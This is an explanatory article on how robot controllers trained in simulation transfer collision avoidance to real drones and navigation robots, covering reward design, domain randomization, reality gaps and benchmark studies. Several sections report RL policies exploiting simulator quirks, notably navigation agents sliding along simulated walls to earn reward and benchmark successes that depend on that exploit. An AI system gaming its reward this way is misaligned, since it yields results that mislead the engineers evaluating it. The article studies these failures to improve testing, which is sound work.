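# Transfer of catastrophe avoidance learned in simulation to real-world deployment

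## Why dangerous failures are rehearsed in simulation, and how the lesson can be lost

Sim-to-real transfer means training a machine's controller in a computer simulation and then running it on the physical machine. Engineers do this with drones, legged robots, robot hands, cars, and the magnets that hold the plasma in a fusion reactor. Much of the appeal is safety, because a controller that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and a simulated crash damages nothing. But a controller that has learned to avoid failures in simulation may not avoid them on real hardware. This is harder to check than whether the machine can do its job, because the worst failures are rare.

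*FlashNav* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained a TurtleBot2 to cross a cluttered room to a goal without hitting anything. The TurtleBot2 is a round wheeled robot, 40 cm across, with a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding objects. It was trained on a simulated floor plan, in a simulator that runs 1,024 copies of the robot at once on a single graphics processor and can compute about 34,000 steps a second. Training produced a policy, which is a learned rule that maps the robot's observations (distances to obstacles, the direction of the goal and its own speed) to its actions (a forward speed and a rate of turn).

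The method was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number that designers assign to events. Here, each metre of progress toward the goal added 2, arrival added 10, and a collision subtracted 10. A large negative reward for a crash or a fall is called a catastrophe penalty.

Many designers also stop the run at the failure, which is called episode termination. In *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025), the run ends with a reward of zero once the robot's upper torso drops below 27.5 cm, so the robot loses everything it would have earned by staying upright. This discourages falling only if the rest of the run would have earned a positive total reward. In a task that subtracts a point for every second, the robot would score higher by falling early. Termination also means that the learner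 gets no experience of what follows a failure, so it learns nothing about limiting the damage or getting up again.

### Why the learner has to crash

The learning algorithm adjusts the policy using rewards from the policy's own runs, so a collision penalty of 10 in the code has no effect until a run includes a collision. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, an early project on indoor drone flight, noted that their drone had to experience collisions before it could learn to avoid them. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give the same reason for training in simulation, since exploring on the real system would mean entering harmful states.

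Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, put the difficulty more generally. If a learner can find out about an action only by trying it, any untried action might turn out well or disastrously, and the learner has no way to tell which. Standard guarantees for trial and error get round this by assuming either that no mistake is permanent or that someone resets the learner after each run. A simulator makes the second assumption true. (Plaut and his co-authors study a different way out, a human mentor whom the learner can ask.)

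A rare failure takes many runs to observe even once. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 runs to stay on its feet, after which it fell about once in 110,000 runs. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 runs, and a learner must encounter it 100 times (a round guess) before its behaviour changes reliably. That takes 10 million runs on average, and about 11.7 million for a 95% chance of at least 100 encounters. A learner that stops after 100,000 runs has a 37% chance of never encountering the failure.

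In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately flew a cheap physical drone into objects 11,500 times in 40 hours of flight, or once every 12.5 seconds. At that rate, ten million runs would take about 35,000 hours, or four years of flying without a break for batteries or repairs.

If each simulated second is divided into 120 steps, the rate used to train 4,096 simulated robots in parallel in *Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints* (2025), ten million 12.5-second runs take 15 billion steps. In *UniLab*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured about a million steps a second for a simulated four-legged robot on one server processor. At that speed, the runs would take a little over four hours. Learning from the data adds time. With 1,024 robots, the full training loop of Wang and colleagues ran at only 31% of the bare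 simulator's speed, a ratio that would lengthen four hours to thirteen. These figures combine results from different machines and exclude camera images, which are slow to render, so they support only a rough comparison between years of real-world running and hours of simulation.

The calculation assumes a fixed failure rate, but the rate changes during training. Uesato and colleagues observed that policies from early in training fail more often than the final one but in related ways, so much of what an agent needs to learn can come from early failures, which are frequent and take little time to collect. However, agents can also forget what they learned. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that RL agents built on neural networks tend to forget catastrophic states once they stop visiting them, and then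 return to them.

A simulator can make a rare failure more common, which is not possible in reality. *FIRE* (2022) does this for a system that decides where to keep backup copies of computing services. At the natural rate of server failures, the system may learn to skip backups to save storage. The simulator raises the failure rate to prevent this, and the algorithm corrects its estimates for the higher rate.

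### A price or a limit

Even a learner that has encountered a failure often enough may end up with a policy that risks it, if the failure is rare and the penalty moderate. In the TurtleBot2's reward scheme, a collision in place of an arrival reduces the reward by 20 points. At one collision in 100,000 runs, that lowers the expected reward per run by 0.0002. RL normally discounts later rewards, so arriving sooner is worth more. With a typical discount of 1% per step, arriving one step earlier is worth roughly 500 times as much as removing the collision risk. The policy that collects the most reward therefore takes the riskier route if it saves even one step.

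The alternative is a safety constraint: a limit on expected cost that the policy must respect, kept separate from the reward. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, write the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, J its expected reward, C its expected cost (collisions, for instance) and d the budget. No amount of speed can buy a collision beyond the budget. The budget does limit an average, though, so it draws no distinction between many scrapes and one rare disaster of the same total cost. And the C that the learner can measure is the simulated one. As and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the real cost can exceed it.

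### The gap between simulator and world

The reality gap, or sim-to-real gap, is the difference between how a simulator behaves and how the real system behaves. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), distinguishes it from the performance gap, which is the difference between how well a given policy does in simulation and in reality. The reality gap can be large while the performance gap is small, because a policy trained in a crude simulator may still work well in reality if it is robust to the simulator's errors. Running a simulator-trained policy on the real system with no further training is called zero-shot transfer, and Wang's group deployed the TurtleBot2 this way.

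Two further terms describe the simulator. Fidelity is how closely the simulator reproduces a given real process, and it can be high for one process and absent for another. For example, the TurtleBot2's simulator registers a collision when any point of the robot's outline lies in an occupied cell of a flat map. This models contact reasonably well but doesn't model what happens afterward. Coverage is whether the simulated training conditions include the hazards that occur in deployment.

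Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a simulator reproduces catastrophes. Aljalbout and colleagues define the gap in dynamics as the average mismatch between simulated and real motion over the situations that the real system visits. Because a walking robot spends very little of its time falling, its simulator could score very well on this measure and still be badly wrong about the half second in which the robot falls.

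### Domain randomization

The most common way to address the reality gap is domain randomization, which means training in many versions of the simulator, with varied physics or appearance, in the hope that reality resembles one of them. Researchers developed it between 2016 and 2018.

Researchers first randomized the simulator's appearance. Sadeghi and Levine trained their drone's camera-based policy in synthetic hallways with random textures, lighting and furniture, using no real photographs. The next year, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, stated the general hypothesis that a model trained in a simulator with enough variety will work in the real world with no additional training. They gave tables and objects random colours, gradients and checker patterns, randomized the lights, and shifted the camera from image to image,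 without trying to make the scenes realistic. They trained their network only to locate objects, which covers the perception part of a robot's task but not its actions.

Randomized physics also had precursors, including controllers trained on a set of slightly different physical models. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) took the idea much further in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, using a robot arm that pushes a puck across a table. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, the friction of the puck and the delay between commands. They drew most of these afresh at the start of each run and then held them fixed. The policy had a memory, so it could in effect infer the physics of a run from its first few moments and adjust.

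Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) then combined physical and visual randomization in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, training OpenAI's robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. The hand earned 5 points for each target position it reached and lost 20 for dropping the block. They scaled masses by factors of 0.5 to 1.5 and surface friction by 0.7 to 1.3, and randomized colours, lights and cameras for the vision system.

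*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes how engineers usually choose the ranges. They first calibrate the simulator against the real machine, then randomize around the calibrated values, so that the ranges have a fair chance of including the real ones. But engineers can vary only what the simulator already represents, so varying friction will not add pedestrians to a simulator that has none. Training also typically maximizes average reward across the randomized versions, so a policy can do well overall and still fail in the few slippery ones, which may include the one that matches the real world. Tangri and Calliess note that domain randomization does not guarantee safety at deployment.

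### Four ways the lesson is lost

The simplest way to lose the lesson is to leave the hazard out of the simulator. The TurtleBot2 trained on a floor plan with only fixed obstacles, but in some of the physical tests pedestrians stepped into the robots' paths. A laser scanner registers a person as another obstacle, so the robot may well steer around them, but nothing in training taught it to expect an obstacle to move. Success rates in the simulator cannot reveal this gap, because they leave out the same hazards as training. Engineers can find it by logging real crashes and near misses and trying to recreate each one in simulation. If no setting of the simulator produces the event, the simulator did not cover that hazard.

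Wrong physics is harder to spot, because the simulation includes the hazard and the policy has practised against it. Simulators commonly reduce contact between bodies to a few points with simplified friction. They also rarely model batteries. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that battery voltage drops under sudden load, which reduces the motors' maximum force. A robot needs sudden force to catch itself when it stumbles, so the simulated recovery may rely on strength that the real machine lacks at that moment.

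The usual way to test a simulator is to record a real run, replay the same commands in simulation and measure how far the two motions drift apart. This works poorly for catastrophes because recordings of careful operation contain almost none. To record one, someone has to push the robot over on purpose or wait for it to fall.

A failure may also have milder consequences in simulation than in reality. In training, OpenAI's robotic hand lost as much reward for dropping a block as it gained from four successes. That penalty is reasonable for a block but would be too small for a glass of acid. The simulator's physics can also be too lenient. Peng and colleagues note that RL policies are prone to exploiting quirks of a simulator to do things that are infeasible in reality, and navigation robots have exploited the way simulated walls respond to a collision. Engineers can look for this in the simulated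 runs, before deployment, by counting contacts as well as successes. They can then make the collision response harsher and train again. If simulated performance collapses, the policy was relying on the lenient physics.

Real sensors also miss some hazards. In the TurtleBot2's simulator, the laser beams and the collision check use the same map, so the simulated robot can detect anything it can hit within the scanner's field of view. A real robot can hit a glass door that its scanner does not detect. Gandhi and colleagues included a glass door among their test sites because depth sensing works poorly on transparent objects. Even a policy that has learned to avoid obstacles flawlessly may drive into the door, because its sensor readings show a clear path.

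If the obstacle is missing from the sensor readings recorded in the seconds before a crash, sensing failed. If it appears in the readings and the robot drove on, the fault lies in what the policy learned or in how the machine carried out its commands. Developers can partly address sensing failures by adding objects to the simulator that stop the robot but let the sensor's beam through.

Most of this evidence depends on real failures, which are rare with a good policy. Uesato and colleagues point out that a tester needs at least 1/ε runs to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. At 12.5 seconds per run, that is six weeks of continuous flight, and an engineer who changes the policy halfway through has to start again.

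## A drone trained on simulated collisions and flown in real corridors

Sadeghi and Levine ran an early test of whether simulated crashes can teach a real machine to avoid real ones. They trained a policy, CAD2RL, to fly a small quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) along corridors using one colour camera, with no depth sensor or map, and tested it in two university buildings in Berkeley. The drone had no destination and only had to keep flying without hitting anything, so its record in the real corridors measures little besides avoidance.

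### How the drone learned

The camera image is divided into a grid of 41 by 41 cells. Choosing a cell means flying toward that part of the picture at a constant speed, so the policy has 1,681 directions to choose from. At each step without a collision, the drone earns

min(1, (d − r) / (τ − r)),

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, r is the drone's radius and τ is a small threshold distance. The reward is 1 while the drone stays at least τ from everything, and it shrinks to 0 as the drone comes within touching distance. A collision earns 0 and ends the episode. The scheme has no catastrophe penalty, so the only deterrent is the later reward that the drone loses.

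Training had two stages. In the first, a neural network learned to predict, for each cell, whether a straight one-metre line in that direction would hit an obstacle. This prediction is only a rough guide to danger, because a drone can often turn away from a wall less than a metre ahead, and can be flying into a dead end even with a clear metre in front of it.

The second stage, RL, trained the network on the outcomes of simulated flights. From a random position in a simulated corridor, the drone set off in each of 1,681 directions in turn, followed its current policy for a few steps, and recorded the total reward. The network then learned to predict these totals from the image at the starting position, so every image had a score for every direction, including those that led into a wall. Collecting the same data in reality would require returning the drone to exactly the same spot 1,681 times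 for each image and crashing it on many of the attempts. A simulator can be reset to any state, so collecting the data there takes only computation.

Sadeghi and Levine built 24 simulated corridors from 12 floor plans and kept three of the plans for testing. They furnished some of the corridors using a set of 21 items and chose wall surfaces from 200 textures, including wood, carpet, stone and metal. They also placed the lights at random and varied the height and angle of the camera. Many of the scenes were deliberately unlike any real building. A network that has to cope with carpeted walls under strange lighting cannot rely on colour or surface pattern to find a wall, so it has to use the geometry of the scene, which real corridors share with simulated ones.

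### Ten collisions in 219 metres

As a baseline, Sadeghi and Levine flew the network from the first stage, which was trained on the same kind of scenes but not on simulated flight. In Cory Hall, where the corridor is about 3 metres wide, CAD2RL had 6 collisions in 164 metres and the baseline had 13 in 162. Sutardja Dai Hall was harder, with a 2-metre corridor, glossy walls and stronger air currents. CAD2RL had 4 collisions there in 55 metres, and the baseline had 7 in 53.

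Training on simulated collisions thus roughly halved the real collision rate, with 10 collisions instead of 20 over almost equal distances. Each policy flew for only about 16 minutes, so the sample is small. If the two policies were equally good, a result at least this favourable to CAD2RL would occur by chance about one time in twenty. CAD2RL also still hit something every 22 metres, at an average speed of 0.23 metres per second.

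The same policy appeared to collide far less often in a virtual corridor made from a 3D scan of Cory Hall. Starting from 60 random positions, it flew 1.2 kilometres without a collision in about 40% of runs. If the collision rate was constant, that implies one collision per 1,300 metres, or about 1/48 of the rate in the real Cory Hall.

The two figures in that ratio measure different things, so it does not give the size of the performance gap. The 40% is a share of runs, each of which stopped at its first collision, while the real figure counts repeated collisions over one total distance. Collisions in the scan clustered at corners, junctions and dead ends, so the rate was not constant, and a drone that settled into an easy loop could fly a kilometre without meeting anything new. The real drone also drifted because of air currents and imperfect stabilization, and had to keep correcting its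 course. Some of the difference surely comes from the reality gap, but these figures are not enough to determine how much.

### A reflection that looked like a corridor

In a separate demonstration, the drone flew past furniture, rounded a corner, went through an opening in a wall and then crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway. Sadeghi and Levine attribute the crash to the lack of reflective glass doors in training.

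But training included no staircases either, and the drone climbed one, stopping halfway only because of a safety limit on its altitude. It also steered around a chair that someone put in its path during flight. The difference is probably how the hazards look. An unfamiliar staircase still looks like something solid in the way, whereas a reflective door looks like more corridor. A policy that has learned to head for open space will therefore fly straight at the door, even after more practice with ordinary walls.

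Sadeghi and Levine compared many versions of the simulator on a simpler task, marking the free space in photographs, because real flights were too slow and too sensitive to air currents and lighting. They took 620 real images in five corridors of the two buildings and used a depth camera to get the correct answers. Networks trained on scenes with fixed textures and lighting did worst. A network trained on the realistic scan of Cory Hall did better, but the one trained on the nine randomized corridors beat it by a substantial margin, even though many of the test images came from Cory Hall.

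This result is good evidence that a simulator need not look real to teach a network to recognize free space. It is weaker evidence against realism itself, because the scan was less varied than the randomized scenes as well as more realistic, and no training set was both realistic and varied. The experiment did not test physical fidelity, since marking photographs involves no air currents or drift. It was also a poor test of glass doors, because depth cameras often misread glass, which made the "correct" answers least reliable for the object that had caused the crash.

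### Adding an hour of real flight

Kang, Belkhale and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Simulation*, used a realistic and varied simulator with 16 environments scanned from real buildings, but its physics was crude. The simulated drone was a camera that moved exactly as commanded, whereas the real one was a 27-gram quadrotor that drifted noticeably. The drone lost 1 point for a collision and received 0 for everything else.

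The policy trained only in simulation flew for a median of 16.5 seconds in a real corridor new to the drone before colliding, usually with a door. Further training on an hour of real flight data from a different corridor reduced the median to 6 seconds. A policy trained only on the real data had a median of 7.8 seconds.

The successful method trained part of the network in simulation and the rest on real data. Kang and colleagues froze the image-processing layers after the drone had learned to interpret images in simulation. They then trained the remaining layers on an hour of real data to predict collisions over the next three seconds for any planned sequence of turns, which taught the drone how it moved in the real world. It then flew for a median of 85.8 seconds out of a possible 86, which took it to the end of the corridor. Each method had only five attempts, but the difference is too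 large to be luck.

The drone must have crashed during that hour, since it collected the data while flying the simulation-trained policy. At one collision every 16.5 seconds, it would have crashed about 200 times. This is only a rough estimate because the corridor was different, but it suggests that the method suits machines that can hit a wall and keep going, such as a 27-gram drone but not a car.

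In harder corridors, the combined method succeeded in 4 of 5 flights with the camera tilted down, 3 of 5 around a curve and 4 of 5 through a zigzag. The simulation-only policy failed every time. Some of the failures on the curve were again collisions with a glass door. The real data contained no glass doors, and Kang and colleagues report that many of those in the simulator were passable. This is a worse fault than leaving glass doors out of the simulator, because the simulated drone could fly through the passable ones without penalty, so training did not teach it to treat them as obstacles.

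### Forests at speed

Later projects mostly replaced colour images with depth images, in which each pixel records a distance. In *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight*, Scaramuzza and Kaufmann (2023) call this abstraction and describe it as a second route to transfer alongside randomization. A depth image contains no paint, wallpaper or shadows, so a designer has much less to randomize.

In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) computed simulated depth images from pairs of simulated camera views, much as a real depth camera does, so the images had similar noise and missing patches. A planning program with a complete map of the simulated surroundings worked out collision-free paths, and the drone's neural network learned by imitating these paths rather than from its own crashes. The network did not have the map. Its inputs were a depth image,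 estimates of the drone's velocity and orientation, and a desired direction of flight.

Loquercio and colleagues then flew the drone 56 times in the real world with no further training. In forests and snowy mountain terrain it never crashed at 3 or 5 metres per second. At 7 metres per second it completed 8 of 10 flights, and both failures happened because an obstacle came into view too late while the drone was turning fast. At 10 metres per second the success rate fell to 60%, with most crashes near openings less than a metre wide. The researchers point to aerodynamic effects, motion blur and drops in battery power, which start to matter at that speed. However, the policy also succeeded in only 60% of runs at 10 metres per second in a simulated forest, and even the planner it had learned to imitate often failed to find a safe path. Much of the failure at top speed may therefore come from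 the difficulty of the task rather than from the transfer to reality.

Other forest flights were less successful or took place in easier conditions. In *LiDAR-based drone navigation with reinforcement learning* (2023), a heavy wooden-framed drone trained among simple geometric trees got through a real forest without touching a tree in 13 of 25 flights, which was noticeably worse than in its simulator. In *AirGym* (2025), which describes a training platform for drones, the drone flew about half a metre above the ground so that its camera would not see tree canopies, which the simulator lacked. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the flight tested the drone only on the parts of a forest that the simulator covered.

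Since 2024, several groups have trained drones with differentiable simulation. A differentiable simulator computes what happens after a command, as an ordinary one does, but also how the outcome would have changed if the command had been slightly different. The learner can use this directly to improve. In *Back to Newton's Laws*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a penalty that grows as the drone gets closer to an obstacle and as it approaches faster. A near miss therefore produces a useful correction, so the learner depends less on crashing by chance. Their simulator treated the drone as a moving point among boxes, spheres and cylinders. The resulting policy flew through a real forest at up to 20 metres per second.

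Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* that this simplification makes flight less safe in tight spaces. They modelled the drone's rotation, the lag of its motors and the delay in its commands, and trained a policy that sets thrust and rotation rates directly. In simulated forests, their policy completed 390 of 400 runs and the point-mass policy completed 382, a small difference that looked larger in real flights. Their drone crossed a very dense forest, with about one tree per square metre, slowing to around 3 metres per second in the thickest parts. When they flew the point-mass policy, the drone bobbed up and down so violently that its camera periodically pointed at the ground, and it crashed. They give no success rate for the real flights, so the crash is informative but doesn't show how large the difference is. It fits the expectation that crude physics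 is good enough until the drone has to make sharp manoeuvres close together.

*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence from counted real flights. The drone flew ten trials at each of three speeds in each of four indoor obstacle courses, 120 flights in all. It had no failures in the two easier courses. In the two harder ones, it failed once at 5 metres per second and three times at 7.

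A separate safety filter also contributed to this record. During flight, it checks each of the policy's commands against the obstacles in the depth image and replaces any that fail a collision-avoidance condition with the closest command that satisfies it. In simulation at 7 metres per second, adding the filter raised the success rate from 52% to 75%. But the filter uses the same camera as the policy, so it cannot protect the drone from anything the camera misses.

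### The racing drone that could not get up

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used real flight data to correct their simulator, whereas the 2019 project had used such data to train part of the policy. They recorded about 50 seconds of real flight by their drone, Swift, and modelled the errors in its simulated motion and in its estimates of its own position. They then added those errors to the simulation and trained the policy further there. Swift raced against three human champions on a course of seven gates.

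In training, Swift lost 5 points for hitting a gate or the ground, and the episode ended. Swift won 15 of its 25 races. Of its 10 losses, 4 followed a collision with a gate, 4 followed a collision with the opponent, and 2 happened because it was slower.

Swift's collisions with gates and with its opponent had different causes. Swift had practised at length with gates in the simulator but still hit some, which is unsurprising for a policy that flies as close to the limit as it can. It could not detect its opponent, because it observed only its own motion, the position of the next gate and its previous command. Kaufmann and colleagues note that Swift flew for the fastest expected time regardless of the state of the race. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the risk of a crash.

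The rules let pilots continue after a crash if their drone could still fly. Human pilots can do this even after hitting something at full speed. Kaufmann and colleagues write that Swift "was not trained to recover after a crash." Its training episodes all ended on impact. They also warn that the system can fail if the lighting changes how the track looks, because its gate detector relies on the track looking as it did in training.

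### What the drones still hit

Drones trained in simulation have become much better at avoiding visible, stationary obstacles. CAD2RL flew along a corridor at 0.23 metres per second and hit something every 22 metres. A decade later, such drones cross cluttered 15-metre courses at 7 metres per second and succeed in at least 8 of 10 attempts on the hardest layouts.

It is less clear how well the drone avoids moving obstacles. The policy used in those 120 indoor flights had trained only among stationary objects, yet it avoided a real obstacle moving at 0.5 metres per second in all 10 trials. Ten successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. In simulation with dense moving obstacles, the policy succeeded in 64 of 100 trials and failed mainly when something approached from outside the camera's view. Mazes are another weakness, according to Li and colleagues, because the policy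 reacts to the current image and has no map for planning a way out.

Glass remains the clearest example of an object that the sensor itself cannot reliably detect. Switching from colour to depth images solved the problems caused by wallpaper and shadows, but *Saranga* (2026) notes that laser scanners and other depth sensors often struggle with glass, water and clear plastic. Engineers are now adding sensors that do not depend on light. *Saranga* describes a palm-sized drone that navigates by ultrasound and was tested on a course blocked by walls of transparent film less than 0.02 mm thick. The drone in *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) weighs under 300 grams and combines ultrasound with a depth camera. It detects the bright reflections that glass produces and fills in the missing surface on its map.

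## Navigation robots that learned to slide along simulated walls

Habitat, a simulator widely used to train indoor robots in scanned buildings, had a fault similar to the passable glass doors in the 2019 drone simulator, but it affected every wall rather than a few objects. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it and kept moving, without losing any reward. Several other simulators and game engines also allow sliding, because it makes movement smoother for a person at the controls. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that navigation policies had learned to exploit this sliding.

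### How a wall becomes a shortcut

The policies were learning PointGoal navigation, in which a robot in an unfamiliar building has to reach a given set of coordinates. It can move forward 25 cm, turn left or right by a fixed angle, or stop. The usual score is success weighted by path length:

SPL = S · l / max(l, p),

where S is 1 if the robot stops within 20 cm of the goal and 0 otherwise, l is the length of the shortest possible path, and p is the length of the robot's own path.

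In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained policies on this task for 2.5 billion simulated steps. The best ones reached the goal in at least 98% of runs in new simulated buildings, with an SPL of about 0.95. Their reward had no term for collisions. It added 1 for each metre of progress toward the goal, subtracted 0.01 for each step, and added 2.5 times the SPL at the end.

Suppose the robot meets a wall at an angle of 30 degrees, and the wall leads toward the goal. With sliding, each forward command moves the robot about 22 cm along the wall, so it covers a metre in five steps. Avoiding contact would take seven steps: three turns of 10 degrees to face parallel to the wall, then four moves forward. The reward for progress is the same either way, but sliding takes two fewer steps, which raises the total reward by 0.02. This difference is tiny, but nothing offsets it because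 contact carries no penalty.

The way Habitat measured path length made the shortcut more valuable. It recorded each step as a straight line between the robot's start and end positions, even if the robot had slid around a corner in between. That line can pass through the wall, making the recorded path shorter than any the robot could really take. SPL cannot exceed 1, but the reduction in recorded length can offset a detour elsewhere in the run.

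A real robot with a bump sensor stops when it touches a wall. The forward command that would slide it along the wall in simulation no longer moves it, so a robot whose policy has learned to keep pushing can stay stuck.

### Nine models in one room

Kadian and colleagues tested whether results in Habitat predict results on a real robot. They set up a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles in three layouts, scanned each layout, and loaded the scans into Habitat. They then trained nine navigation models in other simulated buildings, using three kinds of visual input (colour, depth, and depth estimated from colour). For each kind of input, they trained one model with sliding and two without it, and added random errors to the movements of those two.

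Each model drove 15 routes three times in the replica and three times in the real room, on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours.

To compare the two sets of scores, Kadian and colleagues used what they call the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²),

where sᵢ is the score of model i in simulation, rᵢ is its score in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the models. A value of 1 means that the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones. A value near 0 means that a better score in simulation says almost nothing about the score in reality.

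With the default settings, the correlation was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL. The researchers then tried the replica with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of movement error. Turning off sliding and leaving out movement error worked best, raising the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. They also counted rank reversals, which are pairs of models that swap order between simulation and reality when ranked by SPL. Nine models form 36 pairs, so a random ranking would produce 18 reversals on average. The default settings produced 9, and the retuned settings produced 5.

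The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With nine models, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success correlation runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 before retuning and from 0.41 to 0.97 after it. Kadian and colleagues also chose the settings using the same nine models and the same room on which they reported the improvement, so they did not show that the retuned simulator would rank new models equally well in a different building. With sliding on, nearly all the models had simulated success rates close to 100%, which left little difference to rank them by, so some of the improvement may have come from making the test harder.

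These scores also measure avoidance only indirectly. The researchers ended a run after 40 collisions to protect the robot, so a run with several collisions could still count as a success.

They write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their average results are less extreme. The three models trained with sliding had an average SPL of 0.77 in the default replica and 0.61 in the real room, while the six trained without it averaged 0.63 and 0.55. The drop from simulation to reality was about twice as large for the sliding-trained models, but they still did slightly better than the others in the real room. These differences may not be due to sliding alone, because the sliding-trained models had also practised without movement errors.

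The room may also have been too easy to reveal the habit of sliding along walls. In simulated homes and offices full of furniture, turning sliding off cut the average SPL of models trained with sliding from 0.61 to 0.34, and of models trained without it from 0.63 to 0.46.

### Predictivity and fidelity

Kadian and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a simulator mainly by its predictivity, which is how well results in the simulator predict results in reality. A simulator can have high predictivity without high fidelity. If every model's simulated score were half its real score, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of 1, even though every simulated score would be wrong. Engineers could use this simulator to choose between models, but estimating how often a model will crash would require statistical methods that combine simulated and real trials.

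Adding a realistic feature can also make a simulator less predictive. Real robots never move exactly as commanded, yet the replica was most predictive when it simulated no movement error. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their error model, based on measurements of a LoCoBot, did not match the conditions in their room.

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) compared crude and detailed physics simulation using Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Their crude simulator did not model leg movements or forces. Once a second, it moved the robot's body straight to the commanded position, or left it in place if the move would cause a collision. The detailed simulators computed joint and contact forces 240 times a second. In a real office lobby, the policy trained in the crude simulator succeeded in all 15 of its runs, while policies trained in two detailed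 simulators succeeded in 40% and 67% of theirs.

The crude simulator's policy also kept further from obstacles. It came within 20 cm of one about 3 times per run, compared with 41 and 13 times for the other two. (Spot's built-in collision avoidance, set to act at 10 cm, prevented actual crashes.)

Much of this advantage came from speed, since the crude simulator provided about ten times as much practice in less time. So the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stopping on contact. But it shows that a simulator can leave out nearly all the physics of walking and still train a robot to steer around furniture, provided the robot already has a reliable walking controller. Learning to walk, or to recover from a fall, requires the contact physics that this simulator omitted.

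### What a simulated collision should cost

A robot learns to avoid collisions in simulation only if they set it back as much as real ones would. With sliding on, a robot in Habitat lost nothing by colliding and could even save time. The simplest fix is to make the robot stop on contact. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) turned sliding off and counted a run as a failure after 40 collisions. *Focus on Impact* (2021) also blocked the robot on contact during training. It reports that the real robot then explored without bumping into obstacles or getting stuck, but offers this only as an observation, with no count of runs.

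Other researchers added a collision penalty, usually a very small one. *Communicative Learning with Natural Gestures for Embodied Navigation Agents with Human-in-the-Scene* (2021) subtracts 0.005 for a collision, as much as for five extra steps, and gives 1 for reaching the goal. *IndoorSim-to-OutdoorReal* (2023) subtracts 0.003, as much as for one and a half steps, and gives 10 for reaching the goal. With that penalty, it would take more than 3,000 collisions to cancel out the reward for one arrival, whereas the TurtleBot2 lost as much for a single collision as it gained by arriving. Penalties this small can discourage a robot from sliding along walls, but they would not make it take a long detour to protect a vase. Neither would blocking, which wastes only a few steps per collision.

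Realistic collisions can also make learning harder. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, studied simulated robots that have to find the place shown in a photograph. One policy succeeded in 83.6% of runs when they trained and tested it with sliding, but in only 31.7% when they did both without sliding. Policies trained without sliding kept getting stuck, so they rarely got close enough to the goal to learn what to do there.

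When tested without sliding, the policy trained with sliding succeeded in 54.6% of runs, more than the policy trained without it. After further training without sliding, the sliding-trained policy reached 65.7%. This suggests that harmless collisions can help early in training, as long as the learner later practises with realistic consequences. But a second policy, whose vision system had already learned to compare images, did best when it trained without sliding from the start.

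Sliding was still Habitat's default in 2025. Monaci and colleagues checked the public code of six navigation projects and found that five had turned sliding off. The sixth had left it on, and its published success rate of 92% had seemed to show that a small network could match much larger ones.

### Successful runs with collisions

Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, measured how much the sliding setting still affects results. Their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, covers vision-and-language navigation, in which a robot follows a written instruction such as "go downstairs, turn left, and stop by the kitchen table". They ran six published agents, without retraining them, on 1,839 instructions in simulated buildings, once with sliding and once with blocking. They counted a collision whenever an obstacle cut short a forward movement.

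With sliding enabled, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included at least one collision, depending on the agent. OmniNav, the agent with the highest success rate, also had the highest share of successful runs with collisions. The first collision typically came between a third and halfway through the run, so these were not just bumps on arrival.

Switching from sliding to blocking lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav's rate fell the most, from 67.5% to 31.4%. Depending on the agent, 44% to 91% of the successful runs that had included a collision became failures, compared with 11% to 42% of the collision-free ones, so many of the original successes had depended on sliding. Only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed reported which setting they had used.

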